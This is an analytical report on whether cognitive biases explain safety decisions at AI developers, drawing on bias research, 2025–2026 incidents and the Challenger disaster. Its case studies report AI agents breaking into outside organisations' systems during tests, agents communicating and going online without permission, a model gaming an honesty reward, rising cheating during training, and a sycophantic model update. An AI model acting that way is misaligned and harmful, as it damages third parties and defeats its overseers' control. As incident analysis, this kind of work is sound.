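AI developers employ many able people, but ability does not seem to shrink the bias blind spot. In *Cognitive sophistication does not attenuate the bias blind spot*, West, Meserve and Stanovich (2012) found that if anything it was larger in people with higher cognitive ability. They also wrote that most other biases are weaker in such people, as a LessWrong post, *The New Yorker article on cognitive biases*, points out, though journalists have taken the study to show that clever people are more biased. People without a blind spot were no better at avoiding the biases themselves, so executives who acknowledge their own biases are not necessarily less biased.

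Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022), in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, tested 1,057 people and found a blind spot for all 18 biases they examined. The blind spot's correlation with ability was 0.20, which accounts for only about 4% of the differences between people. They also checked whether people who claimed to be less susceptible to a bias really were, and for five of the six biases tested, the size of the blind spot did not predict how strongly a person showed the bias.

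Mandel and colleagues raise a more basic doubt about the bias blind spot. Participants in these studies read that people in general show a certain bias, and then rate the average person and themselves. They rate the average person high because of what they have just read, but they have learned nothing about themselves. Consistent with this explanation, the ratings of other people varied less than the self-ratings and were more often above the middle of the scale. Part of the blind spot may therefore come from how researchers ask the question, so it is unsafe to treat a low self-rating as proof of self-deception. The same problem matters for companies, because bias training usually begins by telling employees what people in general get wrong.

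Training may do the least for people with the largest blind spots. In *Bias Blind Spot*, Scopelliti, Morewedge and colleagues (2015) developed a questionnaire to measure the blind spot and found that it was distinct from intelligence. Scopelliti said in a Carnegie Mellon University news release that people with a larger blind spot listen less to advice and are less likely to learn from training meant to reduce bias. This doesn't show whether training shrinks the blind spot itself, but it suggests that voluntary self-examination will work worst on the people a company most needs to reach.

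In *Biases in ecological research*, a survey of scientists, respondents thought their own studies were much less at risk of bias than other people's. This gap was twice as large among senior scientists as among those early in their careers. If AI researchers are similar, a company that asks its most experienced people to examine their own decisions may be asking those most likely to deny being biased.

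### Reviewing a decision without its ending

After an incident, everyone at the company knows what went wrong. Hiding the ending from reviewers should help, and Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024), in *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*, measured by how much. They gave 191 Dutch physicians four cases whose quality of care ranged from poor to excellent, and told each physician at random that a case had ended well, that it had ended badly, or nothing at all. For the excellent case the ending made no significant difference. For the others, the share of physicians who rated the care as adequate was as follows:

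| Case (quality of care set beforehand) | Told of a bad ending | Told nothing | Told of a good ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain (good) | 44% | 84% | 88% |
| Trauma (below average) | 9% | 31% | 43% |
| Chest pain (poor) | 5% | 8% | 24% |

A developer that investigates only its incidents reviews every decision knowing that it ended badly. Most physicians who were told of a bad ending condemned even the good care. Physicians who weren't told the ending were best at telling good care from poor. Their ratings of the abdominal and chest pain cases differed by 76 percentage points, compared with 39 points among those told of bad endings and 64 among those told of good ones. Hiding outcomes from reviewers would also expose some poor decisions that turned out well, since three times as many physicians accepted the poor chest pain care when told of a good ending as when told of no ending.

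Knowing the outcome can make reviewers agree more. Two physicians picked at random would give the same verdict on the trauma case 84% of the time if both had heard of a bad outcome, but only 57% of the time if neither had heard anything. If reviewers are unanimous in their criticism after an incident, a company could mistake their shared hindsight for evidence that the fault was obvious. Reviewers may also overestimate how likely the bad outcome was. Physicians who did not know how the abdominal case ended put the chance of a bad outcome at 15%, while those who had heard of one put it at 32%.

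These physicians were answering a simple question, whether the care was adequate, so their answers do not show that blinded reviewers would agree on which biases were present. Zwaan and colleagues did not test this because every case they used included the outcome, and hiding the outcome would not stop the definitions of biases from overlapping. A company that wants verdicts independent reviewers can reproduce would do better to ask whether the team had sufficient grounds for its decision than which bias the team had.

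Blinding reviewers to the outcome is harder at a company than in an experiment, because whoever prepares the file knows what happened. They may keep the one email that seems to have predicted it and leave out forty others that raised different worries. Reviewers should therefore get the complete record as it stood on the day of the decision. They should also review decisions that ended well, or they will guess that every file ended badly. They will still recognise any incident that made the news. A company can avoid this problem by asking for verdicts before each release, while the outcome is still unknown.

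## What do public accounts of decisions at AI developers show?

AI developers don't seem to publish the verdicts that reviewers reach before a release, so outsiders rely on a few detailed accounts that companies wrote after something went wrong and on sworn testimony from one lawsuit. An auditor who applies the bias catalogues to these sources will usually find a matching entry within minutes. It takes longer to check whether an explanation that involves no bias also fits. Each of the four failures and disputes below has such an explanation.

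### An update that felt slightly off

The imaginary release decision at the start of this report, in which good test results outweighed a few employees' unease, has a real counterpart. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

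OpenAI has described in some detail what its staff knew before launching the update. Automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and some worried about a change in its tone and style, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. The company had no pre-release test for sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold the update back on the testers' impressions alone. It launched the update because users had liked the model, and later called this the wrong decision. The company writes "we" throughout, so readers can't tell who decided or what each person thought.

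Confirmation bias fits if the team wanted to launch and therefore gave the favourable numbers extra weight. Overconfidence fits if people trusted the tests more than past results justified. Groupthink fits poorly, because the testers spoke up and the people in charge considered their concern before overruling them.

A gap in the tests explains the launch equally well. The update included a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI thinks that such feedback can favour agreeable answers. The trial then measured whether users liked the result. A model that has learned to please people will tend to do well in such a trial, so the good result was almost no evidence against sycophancy. An unbiased team might have missed this and launched the update, and a test for sycophancy might have stopped even a biased team from launching it.

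The best-supported entry in the catalogue is a modest one, Kahneman and colleagues' question about whether a team considered real alternatives. OpenAI describes only two options, launching and withholding. Staff could also have waited a few days and asked the testers to collect examples of what bothered them. Researchers at the company were already working on similar problems, so staff could probably have run a rough test. The decision therefore looks poor when judged by what people could have found out with reasonable effort.

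This verdict could change if we knew how often testers feel that something is off before an update that turns out well. OpenAI says it had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. If testers were uneasy about all of them, their unease about this one was weak evidence of a problem. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches based on such impressions, even when the measurements look good. If testers are often uneasy about harmless updates, this policy will delay many of them.

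### Two releases and a safety board

OpenAI's deployment safety board is an internal group that reviews models before release. Two episodes involving it came up in federal court in Oakland in May 2026. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later started a competitor, xAI, had sued the company, its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman, accusing them of betraying OpenAI's charitable mission.

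Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified on video that Altman had told her the legal department saw no need for the safety board to review a new model. She said this was incorrect, according to Futurism's *Under Oath*. *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* credits The New Yorker with identifying the model as GPT-4 Turbo. Accounts conflict on whether the model was reviewed. Piedmont Exedra reports that Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended that Altman had released it without a safety review. AI Directory, a weaker source that lists AI tools, reports that Murati had it reviewed anyway.

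NeuronFeed reports that Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety researcher, testified about the other episode. She said Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, had made GPT-4 available in India through its Bing search engine before the safety board had evaluated it. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* describes this as one of the red flags that led OpenAI's directors to briefly dismiss Altman in 2023.

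Altman testified that he had not been trying to deceive the directors and felt bad about what he called misunderstandings, according to KTVU's *Live updates* from the trial. Jeremy Kolter, an AI safety researcher who joined OpenAI's board in August 2024, said that in his experience the company had not put profit ahead of safety. He joined after both episodes, so his evidence is mainly about OpenAI's later conduct. Campbell conceded under questioning that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's.

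On 18 May the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The judge adopted that finding and dismissed his claims of breach of a charitable trust and unjust enrichment. Neither the jury nor the judge ruled on whether Altman had misled Murati, whether GPT-4 Turbo needed the safety board's approval or whether Microsoft should have waited for it.

An auditor would probably begin with anti-authority, as with the executive who skipped a review board in the earlier example. But the right label depends on what Altman believed. He may have misunderstood the lawyers, perhaps because he was hoping for a particular answer, which would be an ordinary mistake with some confirmation bias. If he knew the lawyers hadn't said this, he was lying, and none of the catalogues covers lying. A person can lie without having the distorted beliefs that a bias produces. The closest match is the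 question about self-interest on Kahneman and colleagues' checklist.

Testimony about Altman's character doesn't settle whether he lied on this occasion. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) report in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* that the former director Helen Toner described a pattern of behaviour involving his honesty and his resistance to oversight. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, confirmed that he had written a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", but he later supported Altman's return to keep the company from being destroyed. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reports that Murati also wanted Altman to stay, although she said that he told different people opposite things. A habit of misleading colleagues would make a lie more likely, but a coder has to judge one particular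 conversation.

Directors who complain that a chief executive kept things from them are describing something like Janis's mindguards. But Janis expected mindguards in close-knit groups, and Murati described executives whom Altman had set against each other. In the India case, the anti-authority label would have to apply to people at Microsoft, who may not have known about OpenAI's safety board or may not have thought its rules covered them. If the two companies had never agreed on whose approval was needed, the same thing could have happened without anyone having a low opinion of rules.

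One witness did judge the alleged release of GPT-4 Turbo without regard to its outcome. David Schizer, a nonprofit governance expert paid by Musk's lawyers, said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. His answer assumed that Molo's version of the facts was true. If it was, and the model did no harm, the release was dumb luck, the kind of poor decision that rarely comes to light without a lawsuit.

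### A warning in May, an alert in June, a restart in July

In July 2026, OpenAI models that the company was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Staff had seen signs of trouble well before then. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) together give this sequence:

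| Date | What staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent (a model working by itself on a task) using an improvised message board, and agents going online without permission | The leaders who handled the July incident did not learn of the message board from this |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents using the message board | On-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop |
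| 4–8 July | Heavy activity by agents caused an outage | The security team opened an incident, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the affected service, and testing resumed |
| 19 July | Another alert | OpenAI began to stop the tests |

The main break-in took place between 10 and 13 July, after testing had resumed, and OpenAI didn't realise for about a week that its own agents were responsible. Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to find out whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

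Normalization of deviance may not fit this case, even though agents broke rules for weeks while testing continued. The term is the sociologist Diane Vaughan's name for the process by which repeated departures from a safety norm come to count as normal because nothing has yet gone wrong. People have to see a departure repeatedly to get used to it, and here a research team, the on-call staff and the leaders of the July response each seem to have seen a different part of the problem. The label would suit the on-call staff only if they had been dealing with similar alerts for some time. Invulnerability fits their decision more easily, since they saw something suspicious and let the test run, but that label could apply to almost any decision to continue.

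Premature closure, one of the physicians' labels, fits the July restart. The security team found exposed credentials and an overloaded service, fixed both, and let testing resume. OpenAI says people did not yet understand what the message board and internet access implied about the agents or the company's ability to contain them.

The rival explanation is that nobody had all the information. An engineer who got the 27 June alert without knowing about the May observation had much less reason to stop a test than someone who knew about both. If that is what happened, training on-call staff to recognise their biases would have helped less than a log that every team could read.

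This excuse is more convincing for June than for July. Whether the June decision was poor depends partly on how many similar alerts on-call staff were getting at the time and how many came to nothing. By July, agents had brought down a service, and the company had formally opened a security incident. It would have taken little effort to ask the research teams whether they had noticed anything similar, and at least one team had. Given what people could have found out, the restart was probably the weakest of these decisions.

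OpenAI concedes that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have led to an earlier response. After the incident, it used what it had just learned to improve its monitors, ran them on its training records, and found that cheating and unauthorised communication had been increasing during training. Staff didn't have the improved monitors in May, so a coder should not count this trend as a warning that they ignored.

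### How Anthropic changed its explanation

OpenAI disclosed its part in the intrusion on 21 July. Two days later Anthropic began searching its own test records, found signs of a similar problem and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. It reported the results a week later in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic had told its Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access. Because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside company that provided the test environment, the models did have access, and they broke into the real systems of three organisations. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed the break-ins. In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in records that its first search had missed.

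The relevant decisions in this case were routine ones made earlier on, and nobody seems to have overruled a warning that the internet connection was open. Anthropic let its models attack simulated targets without the usual cybersecurity safeguards because it wanted to measure their full abilities. Afterwards, it generally reviewed only a sample of the test records. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment.

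Anthropic's other security work counts against explaining that as overconfidence or the illusion of control. Since April the company had been putting security ahead of much of its other work, moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy and pausing most new product features, so it was hardly complacent about security in general. But the effort was aimed at other dangers, such as the theft of its models, and overlooked the risks from tests, especially those in other companies' environments. An auditor could call this availability bias, because theft is the danger that comes to mind first. An equally good explanation is that a company with limited staff has to postpone some work, and that each partner may have assumed the other had checked the connection.

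Human reviewers at Anthropic wrongly dismissed some warnings about faulty training environments, the tasks on which models practise. An automated system had marked these tasks as faulty, for instance because a model could earn its reward by cheating, but the reviewers treated the warnings as false alarms and the tasks stayed in use. Anthropic suspects that such faults may have contributed to the incidents. Confirmation bias could explain the dismissals, particularly if the reviewers had helped to build the tasks or wanted to keep them. Overwork could too, because by spring 2026 the company was producing environments faster than it could check them. And if most warnings were false alarms, even careful reviewers would have dismissed a few real ones.

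Anthropic also changed its interpretation of the incidents. In July it described them as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (the model's own goals and conduct), because the models had apparently believed that everything was simulated. In September it wrote that it should not have relied on the models' statements to make such strong claims about what they believed. It now thinks that the models were reckless and that their reasoning was biased towards concluding that the internet was simulated.

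The July interpretation suited the company, since customers will worry less about a badly configured test than about a reckless model. Anthropic says it made the mistake because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly and had done only a preliminary analysis. Its July account also criticised one model's conduct, so it did not clear the models of all blame. Either self-interest or haste could have produced the mistake, and we can't tell which from a single case.

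Anthropic had a much better way to diagnose bias in its models than anyone has for people. It restarted Claude Mythos 5, the model it was most worried about, from chosen points in the record and changed the evidence the model saw. Stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions. The model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Researchers also showed separate copies of the model the same computer outputs without the preceding history, and these copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. An investigator needs this kind of comparison to show that a bias made a difference, but nobody can rerun the events of 27 June with OpenAI's on-call staff knowing what a colleague had seen in May.

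### Decisions to hold back

Developers have also made cautious decisions, some in the same months. In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview, a new model. Staff had noticed it writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks where nobody had mentioned a reviewer, and adding many disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. In April the company froze changes to its training environments for about a month, during which it found faults in more than a tenth of the environments in use.

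In both the February case and the GPT-4o update, staff noticed something odd about a model's behaviour. Anthropic's staff could point to specific examples, while some of OpenAI's testers had only a feeling. Losing three days of training may also have been a smaller setback than withholding a product. Anthropic looks better in this comparison, but it chose to describe its decision in a post defending its safety work, and nobody knows what the model would have done if training had continued.

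In April Anthropic also restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, saying it was much better at hacking than earlier models. It gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. In June 2026 the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. That month Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use with added safeguards. Epoch AI's finding on exploitation supports the view that the company had a reason to be careful in April. This is a simpler explanation than loss aversion, which a critic could suggest, or self-interest, which a more cynical critic could suggest because announcing that a model is too dangerous for general release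 is also good advertising.

In August, OpenAI and Anthropic responded somewhat differently to similar incidents. OpenAI delayed the release of its next model, Astra, and held back some of its training, citing both the Hugging Face intrusion and Astra's own capabilities. Anthropic said it needed no comparable pause, though it had stopped outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models, briefly stopped its own tests, and paused higher-risk training for several weeks.

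Here is how an auditor could criticise some of these decisions, and what the same auditor could have written if the company had chosen the opposite:

| Decision | Label for the decision | Label for the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI launches the GPT-4o update | Confirmation bias, overconfidence | Saliency bias, for letting a few impressions outweigh the data |
| OpenAI's on-call staff let a test continue | Invulnerability | Impulsivity, for stopping a test over one alert |
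| Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview | Loss aversion | Disaster neglect |
| OpenAI delays Astra | Availability bias, after a recent shock | Sunk-cost fallacy, invulnerability |
| Anthropic decides against a general pause | Optimism bias | Availability bias, after a competitor's accident |

The labels alone don't show whether OpenAI or Anthropic made the better decision in August, because that depends on how alike the incidents were. In July Anthropic had stressed that its models went through a connection somebody had left open, whereas OpenAI's had broken out of a sealed environment. That difference justified a milder response as long as the models had honestly misread their situation. The argument became weaker when Anthropic withdrew its claims about what the models had believed. Anthropic did pause the general release of new advanced models in November, but by then it had stronger models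 and more information, so its decisions in August and November may both have been right.

Anthropic's record in the spring also shows a problem with giving a whole company one score for bias. The company was restricting a powerful model, overhauling its training and strengthening its security, while some of its models had an open internet connection during tests that nobody was monitoring closely enough. At least one of the break-ins happened in April, so an average score for that month would hide both the caution and the carelessness.

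### Are the leaders overconfident?

*AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Benjamin Todd, October 2026) compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what had happened and found that nearly everyone had expected too little progress. The general public and superforecasters, people with an outstanding forecasting record, missed by the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Heads of AI companies, whose frequent predictions of rapid progress critics could take as evidence of overconfidence, were slightly too optimistic. Todd himself expected more progress than most people, but he predicted that AI models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and they had reached 94% by September.

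The leaders' forecasts were therefore closer to the truth than those of people with less reason to exaggerate. The leaders may have had an advantage, since they can see unreleased models and partly control how fast new ones arrive. A leader who is nearly right about a date can still be much too confident in it.

None of this measures how confident the leaders are about safety. Predicting a model's abilities next year is a different task from predicting whether a test environment will contain it, and in the poster by Li, people who overestimated themselves on one task did not reliably do so on another. The errors also have different consequences. Investors lose money if a leader expects too much progress, but a safety team that expects too little may build a test environment too weak for the next model. If anything, leaders who slightly overestimated their models should have prepared too thoroughly.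 The Hugging Face intrusion doesn't fit that pattern, perhaps because the people who built the test environments had different expectations from those who made public forecasts.

Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misbehaviour as severe as what it later found, so some confidence about safety was clearly misplaced. But this admission concerns models that had misbehaved. To learn whether Anthropic's staff are generally too confident, an auditor would also need to know what they expected of models that did not misbehave.

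### Why these cases cannot test a prediction

The same problem affects all of the cases, because companies mostly write detailed accounts of failures. Suppose that staff dismiss a warning before 600 of 1,000 decisions, and that harm follows 5% of decisions whether they do so or not. (All these figures are invented.) Then 30 of the 50 harmful decisions and 570 of the 950 harmless ones followed a dismissed warning, which is 60% of each group. Suppose also that investigators uncover 90% of the dismissed warnings when harm has occurred, but that only 10% of the others ever become public:

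| | Harm followed | No harm followed |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 50 | 950 |
| With a dismissed warning | 30 (60%) | 570 (60%) |
| With a dismissed warning that became public | 27 (54%) | 57 (6%) |

Anyone who relied on public accounts would conclude that dismissed warnings are nine times as common before harm as in other cases, even though dismissing them had no effect on whether harm occurred.

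Lawsuits select cases in a similar way. Musk's lawyers had a reason to ask about the model that supposedly bypassed OpenAI's safety board, but not about models that went through it uneventfully. Including cautious decisions doesn't correct this bias, because companies choose which of them to publicise, and disasters that didn't happen can't be counted. Anthropic searched about 481 million records of what its models had done, whether or not anyone suspected a problem, and can therefore say that incidents this serious were rare. But nobody has published a comparable search of the meetings and messages in which staff made safety decisions.

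The coding also has a weakness, because the person who did it knew how every case had ended. Physicians marked about twice as many biases when they knew a diagnosis was wrong, and there is no reason to expect this coder to be less affected. For example, "premature closure" would seem a much less natural label for OpenAI's restart in July if the rebuilt service had worked.

Most of the people who supplied the facts had something to gain. Murati runs a competing AI company. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI employee who testified that Musk once called him a "jackass" for raising a safety concern, has a stake in OpenAI worth more than $50 million. Schizer estimated that Musk's side had paid him between $300,000 and $375,000. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) describes how Musk presented himself as the defender of OpenAI's safety mission, but he told OpenAI's lawyer that his own for-profit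 company posed a safety risk too. Their testimony may still be true, and witnesses under oath, unlike the writer of a company blog post, risk punishment for lying.

Outside reviewers can help if the company lets them see enough. OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate the Hugging Face incident, but only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period includes the break-in but not the May observation or the June alert, so the public has to rely on OpenAI's account of how its staff handled the earliest warnings. Anthropic's agreement with METR is broader. It covers records from outside the period of the incidents, and it lets employees share confidential information in interviews.

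A company's embarrassing admissions deserve more trust than its excuses. OpenAI had little to gain by revealing that its testers had been uneasy about GPT-4o, or that on-call staff had let a test continue after an alert. But a company also chooses which faults to admit. Saying that it should have listened more closely to its testers hurts OpenAI much less than saying that it had wanted to launch regardless, and outsiders who have only the company's account can't tell which is true.

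## Are poor safety decisions caused by biased judgment or by incentives and structure?

A company that explains a bad decision is unlikely to admit that it would have gone ahead whatever its staff thought of the risk. If poor safety decisions mostly happen that way, a list of biases addresses the wrong problem. The objection to bias audits runs like this:

1. People at AI developers often see the danger in what they are doing.
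2. They go ahead because of competition and money.
3. People who go ahead for those reasons would do the same with better judgment.
4. So an audit that corrects their judgment would change little.

### What employees said in 2026

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". He had spent three years at the two companies researching how to train AI models. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports that two Anthropic employees publicly backed some of his claims. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads a team that works on overseeing models, wrote that more senior employees are more concerned. He said companies keep building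 because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

A lot of money is at stake. When Coxon resigned, Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and OpenAI was reportedly aiming for more than $1 trillion.

In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The statement, which appears in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, describes each company and country as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI research. The signers wanted the US government to help develop the means to slow everyone down together, but they did not yet ask for a slowdown.

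By November the warnings concerned particular models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources, who said many employees no longer believed that their companies' strongest unreleased models could be released safely. Some feared that executives would choose profits over safety, while others felt that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. The objection applies to executives who knowingly choose profits over safety, but an audit of judgment might help those who have misjudged the danger.

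Coxon also wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", but that Anthropic's staff understand the risks and are racing because they think no rival would be as responsible. If he is right, better judgment could change more at OpenAI than at Anthropic.

These warnings are good evidence that some people at AI developers see the danger, but weaker evidence that most do, because worried employees have more reason to speak to reporters or sign statements. People can also fear AI in general without seeing the fault in a particular decision. Someone who thinks AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone can still be wrongly sure that a test environment has no internet connection, as people at Anthropic were.

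### Responsible employees, irresponsible company

*Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, an essay from an online forum, argues that a company can take risks that nearly all its employees would reject. In its example, a company must either accept a 10% chance of destroying the world or lose 20% of its market share for certain. Financially, the end of the world is no worse for the company than bankruptcy. If the company is worth 100 and its value is proportional to its market share, the gamble has an expected loss of 10 and the cautious option a certain loss of 20, so a company run only to maximize its expected value would gamble.

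A company's employees might go along with a poor safety decision for several reasons. Those who object may expect that if they refuse, the company will replace them with someone who complies and they will have prevented nothing. If recognising the danger requires three facts and a different team knows each one, everyone may miss it. The company may also hire people who happen to think the risk is small.

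Hiring can distort a company's beliefs even if nobody reasons badly. Suppose the true risk is 10%, and potential applicants' estimates are spread evenly between 0% and 20%, so their average is correct. If only those with estimates below 5% are willing to take the job, the average inside the company is 2.5%. An auditor who checked how each employee had reached an estimate might find nothing wrong, but would see the gap by comparing employees' estimates with those of outsiders.

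An OpenAI employee who commented on the essay thought selective hiring was "very real", because many people who worry about extinction refuse to join. The employee doubted that keeping teams apart explained much, and said people rarely get fired for caring about extinction, though some feel sidelined and leave. The employee also guessed that the vast majority of colleagues did not take the risk of extinction seriously. This is one person's impression, but it fits Coxon's description of OpenAI. It also counts against the objection, since people who join a company because they think the risk is small are misjudging the danger, even if the cause lies in hiring.

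### Managers who know and go ahead

The objection fits what sociologists call an amoral calculator, a manager who weighs the gains from breaking a rule or causing harm against the likely penalties and goes ahead if the gains are larger. Vaughan (1998), in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, reviews the evidence that such managers are common and finds it weaker than most people assume.

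The best-known example is the Ford Pinto, a car with a dangerous design flaw. An internal memo compared the cost of a safer design with the cost of the expected accidents, valuing a human life at $200,000, and Ford kept producing the car. In another famous case, electrical equipment executives admitted they had known price fixing was illegal. But when the criminologist Peter Grabosky examined 17 cases of misconduct by public bodies, he found careful weighing of costs and benefits in only 2.

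Grabosky's count covers public bodies, which have no shareholders, so it may understate how often companies calculate. But even the Pinto memo is ambiguous, because managers could put a price on a life without feeling they had anything to hide. Frank Cullen, who studied the case closely, told Vaughan that Ford's managers may have regarded the decision as "simply good business", in line with the norms of their company and industry.

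### How NASA came to launch Challenger

Vaughan expected to find amoral calculators at NASA, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Cold weather had weakened the O-rings, rubber seals that kept hot gas inside the booster rockets. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had advised against launching below 53°F, and it was 36°F at lift-off. NASA needed frequent flights because it earned money carrying commercial satellites. The accepted explanation was that NASA managers had overridden the engineers to keep to the schedule and had broken the rules by not telling their superiors about the warning.

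Vaughan drew on more than 200,000 documents from NASA and its contractors and found that the supposed violations had followed NASA's rules. She concluded that the Challenger launch was a mistake that had developed over years.

The engineers had not predicted damage to the boosters, but they were not very alarmed when it appeared, because they expected surprises from a new kind of spacecraft. Each time, they treated the damage as an increased risk, looked for a cause, fixed it, and then classified the risk as acceptable. Most flights came back with no booster damage, so the incidents seemed unrelated. The engineers also compared each new problem with the damage they had already accepted, which made the new problem seem like a small change. Vaughan named this process normalization of deviance.

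Two features of the organisation sustained the engineers' belief. Concern about cost and schedule discouraged them from halting flights for long tests, and following every procedure reassured them that their assessment was right. Outsiders could not easily correct them because the shuttle had 60 million parts, and senior reviewers had to rely on what each team told them about its own. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy, meaning that the division of work keeps information from people who could act on it, even when nobody is hiding anything.

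On the evening before the launch, 34 people in three places discussed the cold by telephone. The contractor's engineers had rushed to prepare their charts before midnight, when expensive launch preparations would begin. NASA managers found errors in the charts that contradicted the engineers' argument, and they challenged the engineers harshly. The contractor's representatives then left the line to confer, and their managers reversed the engineers' recommendation. People elsewhere didn't know that the engineers still objected. They had expected the launch to be stopped, but the engineers didn't know this. All but one of the contractor's engineers expected further damage but no catastrophe. The one who feared a catastrophe said nothing on the call because he didn't think it was his place to speak.

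After the accident, two investigators who were not engineers plotted temperature against booster damage for all the earlier flights. The plot showed a clear link, and the engineers had had the data all along. Vaughan thinks NASA should have accepted its experts' unease without demanding numbers, because the conditions were new. OpenAI reached a similar conclusion about its testers' unease after the sycophantic update.

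The engineers underestimated the risk, and an auditor could call them overconfident, but Vaughan argues that other people in the same jobs would probably have made the same mistake. She considers punishing managers appropriate but insufficient, because their replacements face the same pressures. The same reasoning applies equally to training one manager to recognise biases. NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003 after foam struck its wing, and the investigating board, which included Vaughan, reached findings similar to those on Challenger.

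In her account, the engineers knew that the seals got damaged but believed the damage was tolerable. This also complicates the claim by Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, that the hazards behind Challenger and other disasters were well known beforehand but that social, political and economic factors kept people from acting on them. If an investigator had asked the engineers whether they knew about the problem, they would truthfully have said yes, and the investigator could have mistaken them for amoral calculators.

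### Is the same thing happening at AI developers?

In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) think AI developers are prone to the same drift. They compare the developers with NASA, with the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a reactor partly melted down in 1979, and with Boeing, whose 737 MAX crashed in 2018 and again in 2019.

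| Mechanism | In past disasters | At AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | NASA's engineers had to prove a launch unsafe in order to stop it | Rivalry between companies, and between the US and China, puts the burden of proof on those who urge caution |
| False assurance from past success | Each safe flight made the next approval easier | Companies treat uneventful releases and good test scores as evidence of safety |
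| Structural secrecy | Plant operators handled small faults informally, and the information never reached people who could act | Safety researchers' findings may not reach those who decide on releases |
| Weakened oversight | Boeing's own employees did much of the safety certification for the regulator | Developers write, apply and enforce their own safety frameworks |

A record of releases without disaster can give false assurance. If every release carried a 5% chance of disaster, a company would still have about a one in five chance of getting through 30 releases unharmed (0.95³⁰ is 0.21). A clean record over 30 releases therefore can't rule out a risk that most people would find intolerable. The record is even weaker evidence if each model is more capable than the last, because it then covers only models less capable than the one awaiting release.

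The case for weakened oversight is less convincing. Barkett and colleagues describe AI regulation as "embryonic", and outside supervision that barely existed cannot have weakened much. By September 2026, three American states had passed safety laws for frontier AI. Developers largely assess their own work, but they have done so from the start, so self-assessment is not a result of drift.

Barkett and colleagues chose three organisations that had failed. Such cases can show that competent, well-meaning people can drift into catastrophe, and which warning signs to look for. The researchers acknowledge that, having chosen only failures, they can't tell how likely this drift is. They also concede that engineers can inspect an O-ring far more easily than a model's goals, and that AI developers pay more attention to these risks than NASA or Boeing did at a comparable stage.

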